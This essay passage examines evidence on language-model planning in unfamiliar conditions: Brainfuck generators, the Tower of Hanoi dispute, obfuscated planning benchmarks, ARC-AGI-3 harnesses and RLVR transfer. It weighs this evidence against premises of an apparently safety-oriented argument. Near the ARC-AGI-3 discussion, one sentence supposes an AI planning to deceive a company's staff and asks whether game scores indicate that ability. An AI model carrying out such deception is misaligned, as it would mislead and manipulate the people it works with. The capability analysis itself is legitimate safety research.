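The logs show how Opus 4.6, one of the stronger agents, used these means. It wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that named cells, tracked the pointer and stored each decimal digit in a separate cell. With this library it generated a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters, which passed all six tests. It kept using the library for later problems. The prompt had not suggested using a program in a familiar language to generate one in the unfamiliar language, which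 Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

The researchers forbade generators to test how much they mattered. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. When generators were allowed again but had to be in JavaScript or Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus 4.6 solved 63 and 55. So the agents needed a familiar language to do well, but it didn't have to be Python.

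The drop probably overstates how much generators mattered, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' shell, which also took away other useful tools, such as scripts for testing a program on many inputs. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck by hand instead of generating it with Python, compared with 5 in EsoLang-Bench. Only 20 of the 80 problems are in the easiest group, so at least nine of the 29 were harder, and no model in the earlier study had solved any of the harder problems. Some of what looked like an inability to write Brainfuck was therefore a result of the working conditions.

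### Planning around ignorance or escaping it

On one reading, the agents planned ways to work around what they didn't know. When a program it had written by hand failed, Opus built a tool that made such mistakes less likely, tested it and kept it for later. That looks like planning rather than recall. In another Brainfuck session, run under looser rules, Opus had to find the least common multiple of two numbers. It combined its earlier work on greatest common divisors and multiplication, and reordered the steps when it ran short of memory cells.

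On the other reading, the agents' competence was still limited to their training distribution, and they got around this limit by working in a language they knew. They wrote Python, which makes up a large part of any model's training data, and generated the Brainfuck from it mechanically. When generators were banned and the agents had to write Brainfuck directly, both lost more than half their score on it, which supports this reading.

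Both readings can be true, but the second explains less than it seems to. A model can write a working generator only if it understands Brainfuck, because every Python function has to emit the right Brainfuck code. Fluency in familiar languages was also not enough. GPT-5.4 mini scored 81.5% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, and the full GPT-5.4 scored 84.1%, but they solved 5 and 79 problems in Brainfuck, respectively. A plausible explanation for this gap is that the full model was better at finding and carrying out a workable strategy.

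But reading the use of Python as an escape does point to a limit on what the study can show. The problems were standard exercises that the models could already solve, so the agents had to plan how to express a known algorithm, not how to reach an unfamiliar goal. They could go through Python only because programs can generate other programs. A model negotiating with an unfamiliar kind of opponent can't use Python to generate the negotiation in the same way. We also don't know what the closed models saw in training, which may have included other people's Brainfuck generators. Sharma and colleagues accordingly claim only that the languages are much rarer than mainstream ones, not that they lie outside the training distribution.

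### What the weaker agents lacked

All the agents had the same documentation, unlimited test runs and a persistent workspace, yet Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5 each solved only four or five Brainfuck problems, so these means were not enough for them. When the number of test runs per problem was limited, Haiku stayed near the bottom whether it had three runs or unlimited runs, while Opus improved with each increase. Opus also used fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.6 on the first 20 problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, so its better results did not come from writing more.

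Sharma and colleagues then gave three of the weaker agents the strategy Opus had worked out. In one condition, the agents received a written description of how to build a generator, store numbers digit by digit and test the result. In another, they also received helper code, but no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
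|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice had almost no effect, but with the code Sonnet matched Opus's own Brainfuck score. Sonnet apparently lacked the ability to turn the idea into working code more than it lacked the idea itself. It is debatable how much of the work the supplied code did. The Brainfuck library already contained routines for arithmetic and for printing numbers, which are much of the difficulty in many of the problems. The Befunge-98 code was only a small simulator for checking programs. The agent could already run Befunge programs through the harness, so it isn't obvious why the simulator raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 11 to 64.

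Sonnet rose from 12 to 64 with no change to its weights once it had a few files that another model had written, so a low result can underestimate what a model could do. Haiku is a better candidate for a real lack of skill, because it did not improve with advice, code or unlimited testing.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A similar argument took place a year earlier over puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, so 8 disks need at least 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors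 and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop generalizable problem-solving for planning tasks, which is close to premise 2.

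Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the experiments had measured something other than reasoning ability. The decisive objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the Apple team had marked models as failing at impossible tasks. The team has since dropped those cases. Lawsen also noted that the block-stacking prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the grader accepted either.

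Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of room or stopped early to avoid doing so. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 or 13 disks at most. In one output he quotes from another person's replication, the model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop there to avoid excessive length. This would mean the model stopped before reaching the limit of its ability. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

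The room objection explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the earlier ones. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and answered that the collapse begins at seven or eight, far below the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen mentions a calculation that helps to judge this. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T tokens right with probability

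$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{T}$$

If a model has a 0.9999 chance of getting each token right, it has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error, so rare errors can ruin a long answer. But at the same error rate, it would complete the 255 moves of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi more than three-quarters of the time. The models' actual error rate was much higher.

Lawsen's programming test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model can write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools for a related reason. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and is testing the student's understanding.

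In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

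Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases of River Crossing and got a quite different result. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because, with a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings but hardly any search. With a boat for three there is no such routine, and most sequences of crossings lead to a forbidden combination.

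After these replies, the claim that reasoning models collapse on River Crossing as it grows no longer holds up, and neither do the results for the tallest towers. The failures at around eight disks still hold up, as does a finding that neither reply tested. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and performance did not improve. They got the same result with a puzzle about jumping checkers, which has a less familiar solution.

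They treat this as further evidence against the models' reasoning, but it counts against one version of premise 2. If the models had failed because they didn't know a method, supplying one should have helped. The models seem to have lacked the ability to carry out a known method reliably over many steps. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern in Brainfuck, where code that carried out part of the strategy helped but a description of the strategy didn't. A defender of premise 2 can reply that a model hardly has a procedure if it can't execute it. That is fair for a model working alone, but a harness that runs code can make up for this weakness without any change to the model.

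### When a variant gap is evidence of a missing procedure

A variant gap supports premise 2 when the model has shown that it understands the new rules, has enough room and some way to test its attempts, and still gives wrong answers to solvable problems. The problems should also require some search and be short enough that bookkeeping is not the main difficulty. GPT-5.4's gap of about 90 points in EsoLang-Bench met few of these conditions, and anyone who concluded from it that the model could not apply its algorithms in a new language would have been proved wrong within three months.

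How much help a test should allow depends on what it is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know what a model's weights can do unaided has good reason to forbid tools, as the Apple team did, but the result may be a poor guide to what an agent with a computer can do. Premise 4 is about what systems will do in the world, where developers already give them computers.

The small River Crossing puzzles are better evidence of a weakness in planning than the tall towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, so length and bookkeeping probably don't explain the failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed three pairs but had trouble with four and five. However, neither team let its model try moves and see which ones broke the rules, so feedback might have helped. Haiku 4.5 had feedback, a reference card and working code, and still solved only 7 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck.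 But it solved 65 of the same problems in Whitespace, so it probably didn't fail in Brainfuck because it lacked any general procedure for programming in an unfamiliar language.

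## How planning on unfamiliar tasks has changed across model generations

Premise 3 is the forecast that future systems will lack a general planning procedure because current ones do. The models that failed Mystery Blocksworld in 2024 have had several successors, so we can check how the same forecast would have done if made then. Researchers have tested newer models on harder problems of the same kind, with and without meaningful names, and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules before planning with them. Scores have risen steeply on both, but the rise has more than one possible explanation.

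### Blocksworld in two vocabularies

Three blocks are enough to show why Blocksworld requires planning. Suppose block c sits on block a, block b is next to them on the table, and the goal is to stack a on b and b on c. Completing one half of the goal at a time doesn't work. Clearing a and putting it on b first covers b, which still has to go onto c. Putting b on c first leaves a underneath both blocks. The shortest solution takes six moves.

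| Move | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack c from a | Feast c from a |
| 2 | Put down c | Succumb c |
| 3 | Pick up b | Attack b |
| 4 | Stack b on c | Overcome b from c |
| 5 | Pick up a | Attack a |
| 6 | Stack a on b | Overcome a from b |

In the Mystery version, c craves a at the start, and the goal is for a to crave b and b to crave c.

Claude 3 Opus's score of zero on Mystery Blocksworld in September 2024 was one of a series of poor results that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues had published since *PlanBench*. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) summarizes the group's findings after *PlanBench*. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt was narrowly fitted to the problem. Models made their plans worse when they criticized them, but feedback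 from a reliable checking program improved the plans. OpenAI's early reasoning models did much better than their predecessors but were still unreliable on larger and obfuscated problems, and o1-preview recognized only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

The Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench are small. Corrêa and colleagues point out that they have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves.

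### New tasks in eight planning domains

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on much harder problems. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, in which researchers compare planning programs. Besides Blocksworld, the domains were pushing boxes onto marked squares (Sokoban), running an elevator (Miconic), coordinating planetary rovers (Rovers), delivering packages (Transport), painting patterns on a floor (Floortile), serving sandwiches to children with allergies (Childsnack) and collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner). The team generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

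Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A validation program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The researchers then repeated the test with random strings in place of every action, predicate and object name. Unlike "attack" and "feast", random strings have no everyday meaning that could mislead a model.

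For comparison, they ran three classical planners, conventional programs that search for a plan, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 tasks. DecStar solved 227 and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. Both had won a track of the 2023 competition. Renaming does not affect these programs. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each language model solved, with retention ratios calculated from the scores.

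| Model | Standard names | Obfuscated | Tasks lost | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 64 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 19 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 53 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 30 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 14 | 0.94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners when the tasks used standard names. When random strings replaced those names, it still beat two of the planners and came within three tasks of the best one. A 2024 prediction that later models would also fail without meaningful names would have been wrong within two years.

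But Gemini's lead over the planners was uneven. It solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack (44 to 23) and Spanner (45 to 30), which both have repetitive action patterns. It solved fewer in Rovers (16 to 31), Miconic, Sokoban and Transport. A different choice of domains could easily have reversed the overall order.

The retention ratio does not rise steadily from one model to the next. DeepSeek-R1, tested on much harder tasks, kept the same share of its score as the older Qwen model did in the experiment by Debnath and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 88%, more than GPT-5, a later model that solved more of the standard tasks. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept about the same share but solved 61 more of the obfuscated tasks, which lack meaningful names. Judged by the ratio, the two Gemini models were about equally brittle, but the increase in obfuscated tasks solved seems more relevant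 to a forecast about planning in unfamiliar conditions.

Small differences in the table mean little. Renaming can't make a problem easier to search, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 39 obfuscated Blocksworld tasks and 35 standard ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks with random names than with real ones. Some of this is probably luck, since each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of reasoning on obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of the 14 tasks it lost.

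### A newer model that did badly

GPT-5.4's results on another test seem to contradict the upward trend. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, later extended to newer models) tested the model on PlanBench without tools. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and 7.3% of a set of obfuscated logistics problems, while Google's small Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% and 97.5%, respectively.

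GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% across the four PlanBench tasks in the study, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so a setting such as low reasoning effort may be responsible. La Malfa and colleagues also graded these plans less strictly than those in the competition domains, using a language model to compare each plan with a reference answer instead of a program to execute it.

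GPT-5.4 did much better as part of a system that translated each problem into PDDL and passed it to a classical planner. The system solved every problem in both obfuscated sets. GPT-5.4 therefore understood the renamed rules well enough to write them formally, and its difficulty was in finding or writing out the plan.

### Did Gemini recognize the old domains?

Google's models expose their reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether Gemini recognized the original planning domains after random strings had replaced every name. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. For instance, it recognized a grid with boxes to push as Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

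| Domains | Standard names | Obfuscated | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized | 104 | 97 | 0.93 |
| Four that it did not recognize | 141 | 134 | 0.95 |

If Gemini had relied on translating the names back, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize, but it lost seven in each group. This is the best evidence in the study against the idea that the model was merely recalling familiar domains. It isn't conclusive, because a model can use a pattern it learned from Spanner problems without writing the word "Spanner", and because the unrecognized group includes the two repetitive domains in which language models do best.

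All eight domains were public before Google trained the model, so the study tested new tasks in old domains. Premise 4 is about planning outside trained domains, which is a larger step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues moved slightly in that direction by inventing two domains, one where the planner assigns internet traffic to servers and another where it places hospital patients in suitable beds. These were not systematically harder for the models than Blocksworld and two other classical domains. But plans in the new domains took at most 11 steps, while some in the classical logistics domain needed 63, and the shorter plans may have offset any difficulty from unfamiliarity. The paper is from October 2026 but tested older models, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which don't reason at length before answering.

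In the same study, the best success rate fell from 77.5% when models wrote out a whole plan to 40% when they had to act one step at a time, with an illegal action ending the attempt. The drop was avoidable, because a model could have written its whole plan first and then carried it out. The models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although they could do so at any time.

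### Cost and shortest plans

The classical planners usually solved a task within seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

The models also only had to find a plan that worked, which is easier than finding the best one. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works and takes hardly any search, but it can waste many moves. Classical planners are still far ahead in optimal planning, which requires a shortest plan. These limits matter a great deal to a company choosing warehouse software, but they are less reassuring about safety, because an inefficient plan can still reach its goal.

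### Games without instructions

Unlike the planning tests above, which state the rules and the goal in the prompt, ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to discover both. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Each game is shown as a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and allows a handful of actions, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games on which the organizers test commercial models, and 55 private games for a competition. At least two people without special training solved each game.

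A player needs to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and then plan. A low score can result from a failure at any of these stages, so it is not specifically a measure of planning. The scoring also takes some care to interpret. For each level a player completes, the score depends on the number of actions:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{player's actions}}\right)^{2}$$

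*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) caps the score for each level at 115% and gives later levels more weight. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model gets 1% for a level if it takes 100 actions and the human baseline is 10. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games, and moderate gains in efficiency can raise the score sharply.

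The human baseline also changed. The Decoder reported in March that it was the second-best of ten first-time players, but by September ARC Prize was using the median among players who completed the level. This change alone could not explain the later rise in scores, since even doubling the baseline would at most quadruple a score.

### What went wrong in the spring of 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every model scored below 1% on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 followed soon after and scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their replays and reasoning traces. Coding agents did the first pass, and a person checked the findings.

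Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to work out what it was for. In one game, Opus discovered by its fourth move that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped or poured paint. But it never combined the two to turn the container the right way and paint the target pattern.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea. This is close to what premise 1 predicts, and it may be worse than ignorance, because familiarity with other games misled the model.

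Even success could mislead the models. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the next one required the real mechanic, which was pushing and matching shapes. Opus kept relying on its mistaken theory and never recovered.

OpenAI later identified another cause of its models' low scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the history grew long it lost the oldest moves too. Bigio and Sanders changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarize old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from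 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI was testing its own product, and it did not rerun GPT-5.5. Still, a model that loses its reasoning after each move will have trouble developing a theory of the game, so some of the apparent inability to learn was probably due to missing memory. People taking the test could remember their reasoning between moves.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

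Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly over the summer. The table shows percentage scores on ARC Prize's standard harness. The Claude Opus 4.8 score comes from Alberto's newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the Claude Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37 |
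| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. On the first harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Many people compared the 7.8% with the 99.9% instead, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses.

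The standard harness is better for comparing developers, since every model gets the same minimal interface and has to select which notes to keep. The provider's harness is better for estimating what a deployed system could do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on, but not a harness built to solve the benchmark.

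ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six reasoning-effort settings. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness, far more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. Keeping track of the game seems to have mattered more than deliberating at length before each move. At maximum effort on the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the game's levels.

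Astra's notes also suggest that it was planning. In a compact notation of its own, it recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it intended to make. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Opus had similarly built a tool to get around its trouble with Brainfuck, but Astra also had to discover the rules of the games.

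Harnesses can raise the scores of older models too. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. The paper reports 99% on the public games for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model's weights. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the researchers used the second model to rerun games with low scores, then kept the better score. If the result holds up on hidden games, much of what Opus 4.8 lacked on the official test was a good way of working. But a harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a game. The Decoder describes a handcrafted harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

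Scores have apparently kept rising since October. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December report on a small news site, lists scores on the standard harness of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini scored 97.5% with Google's own harness. These figures still need confirmation from ARC Prize itself.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so an action in a given position always has the same effect, and closed-ended, so each game has a fixed goal. A plan to deceive a company's staff would have to allow for people who react unpredictably, so a high score on these games is not direct evidence that a model could make such a plan.

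### Training towards the test

Some of the rise may come from training aimed at the tests. ARC Prize says that nobody can memorize the ARC-AGI-3 games because most of them are hidden, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of games in the same style.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) believe something like this had already happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. In those tests, the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. The models received the grids as plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colors. Gemini 3 Deep Think still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC's color code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data, though they can't tell how much it helped.

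Similar doubts apply to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compared its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of a particular genre, although he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

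Planning problems in PDDL are even easier to train on. A developer can generate any number of them, replace the names with random strings and have a program check the plans, which is what RLVR requires. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they train on such problems.

If the objection is right, the models have been trained in more domains while still not learning to plan in general, which would help the sceptic on premise 2. But it would also make the safety argument less reassuring, because developers could remove a weakness within months once someone had built a test for it. A failure today would then be weak evidence of what next year's models will be unable to do.

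### Tests chosen because models fail them

New benchmarks are not a random sample of unfamiliar tasks. Chollet and colleagues say they design each version of ARC to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Low scores at launch therefore largely reflect this design and exaggerate how badly models do on unfamiliar tasks in general.

The same selection can exaggerate later progress. Suppose a designer drafts 100 games and keeps only the 50 that the current model fails. The next model also solves 50 of the original 100, but which games it solves is unrelated to which ones the first model solved. On the published test, the first model scores 0% and the second about 50%, although neither is better overall.

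This effect can't account for all of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Selection can raise the next model's score only to its average across all the games the designer might have kept, so a model that scores 99.9% must be very good at this type of game. The competition domains are less affected by selection because their organizers chose them in 2023 to compare planning programs, not because language models failed at them. The rise from GPT-4.1's 20 tasks to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 is therefore probably the cleaner measure of progress.

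Designers will keep finding tasks that new models fail. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, focused on creating new ideas. If models score near zero at launch, that will be weak evidence of a permanent limit, since models also scored near zero when ARC-AGI-3 launched. But the fact that designers can still find such tasks is some evidence for premise 1. Chollet's criterion for general intelligence is that people can no longer find tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

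### One rise with several possible causes

The scores don't show what caused the improvement. Between generations, developers may change a model's size, its training data, its reinforcement learning and how long it reasons, and they disclose little about these. Anthropic, for example, has not explained the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

One comparison suggests that training models to reason improves their planning. DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 157 standard tasks. GPT-4.1, which came out three months later and was not trained this way, solved 20, so release date can't explain the difference. But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause.

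The cause of the gains matters for premise 3 because it changes the forecast. If scale is responsible, planning should improve even in domains where nobody trains for it. If the gains come from practice on problems with checkable answers, models could become excellent at planning delivery routes but stay weak at planning negotiations. Both explanations fit the rising scores, so researchers can tell them apart only by training models under controlled conditions and testing them on tasks left out of training.

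## Whether reinforcement learning on reasoning carries over to untrained tasks

Corrêa and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning explains GPT-5's jump in planning, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. In 2025 and 2026, however, several groups trained smaller models on one kind of problem and tested them on another. Their results matter for premise 3, the forecast about future systems, because RLVR could make a model better at planning a negotiation only if skills from mathematics and code carried over.

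### How a reward for correct answers could teach a method

The main alternative to RLVR is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, often from a stronger model. Training makes every token of those solutions more likely, including tokens from steps that didn't matter. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It may end up reproducing a fixed sequence of steps even when they don't suit the problem.

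Under RLVR the model writes its own attempts and can reach the answer by any route. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, explain how a verdict on the final answer alone can still reward good intermediate steps. Let p<sub>t</sub> be the probability, after t tokens, that an attempt will end in a correct answer. Let R be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For an attempt of T tokens,

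$$R - p_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(p_{t+1} - p_t\right)$$

because the intermediate terms cancel and the last probability is either 1 or 0. Pang and Wang prove that, on average, training strengthens or weakens each token in proportion to its own term in this sum.

Suppose a model starts a problem with a 30% chance of solving it (the numbers here are invented). A wrong step lowers the chance to 10%. The model then checks its work and undoes the step, which raises the chance to 50%. Splitting the rest of the problem into two easier parts raises it to 80%, and the model then reaches the right answer. The wrong step gets a credit of −20 points, checking and undoing it +40, the split +30 and the final steps +20.

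The usual algorithm doesn't calculate these numbers. It compares each attempt with a group of other attempts at the same problem and gives every token in the attempt the same credit, so a lucky success can reinforce a useless step. But over many attempts, useless steps appear in failures about as often as in successes, so their credit averages out. Checking, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts help with many problems, so they should gain credit throughout training, while a remembered fact about one problem gains credit only on that problem.

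But the same algorithm also gives a reason to expect less transfer, because it can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RLVR might therefore just make existing habits more frequent. The reward also doesn't favor general methods, since a trick that works only on the training problems gets the same reward as a sound method.

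### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The researchers started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had not been post-trained. For SFT, a larger model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used only the answers. Both versions improved greatly at mathematics, with scores on the 2024 AIME rising from 13.0% to 52.0% after SFT and to 55.7% after reinforcement learning. The table gives scores, in percent, on subjects outside the training data.

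| Test | Subject | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
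| HalluEval | Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Huan and colleagues group the first four tests as "other reasoning" and the last four as "non-reasoning". To measure transfer, they take the average relative gain over the base model in each group of tests and divide it by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

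Here B<sub>g</sub> is the set of tests in group g and R<sub>b</sub> is the score on test b. A Transferability Index (TI) of 50 means that scores in the group rose half as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. A negative index means the group's scores fell.

On the non-reasoning tests, the index was 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for SFT. Much of this difference comes from SFT lowering the model's scores, some so far that the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's token probabilities much less than SFT did. On mathematics, the words whose probabilities it changed most included connectives such as "But" and "So", which fits the idea that it reinforces general habits of reasoning.

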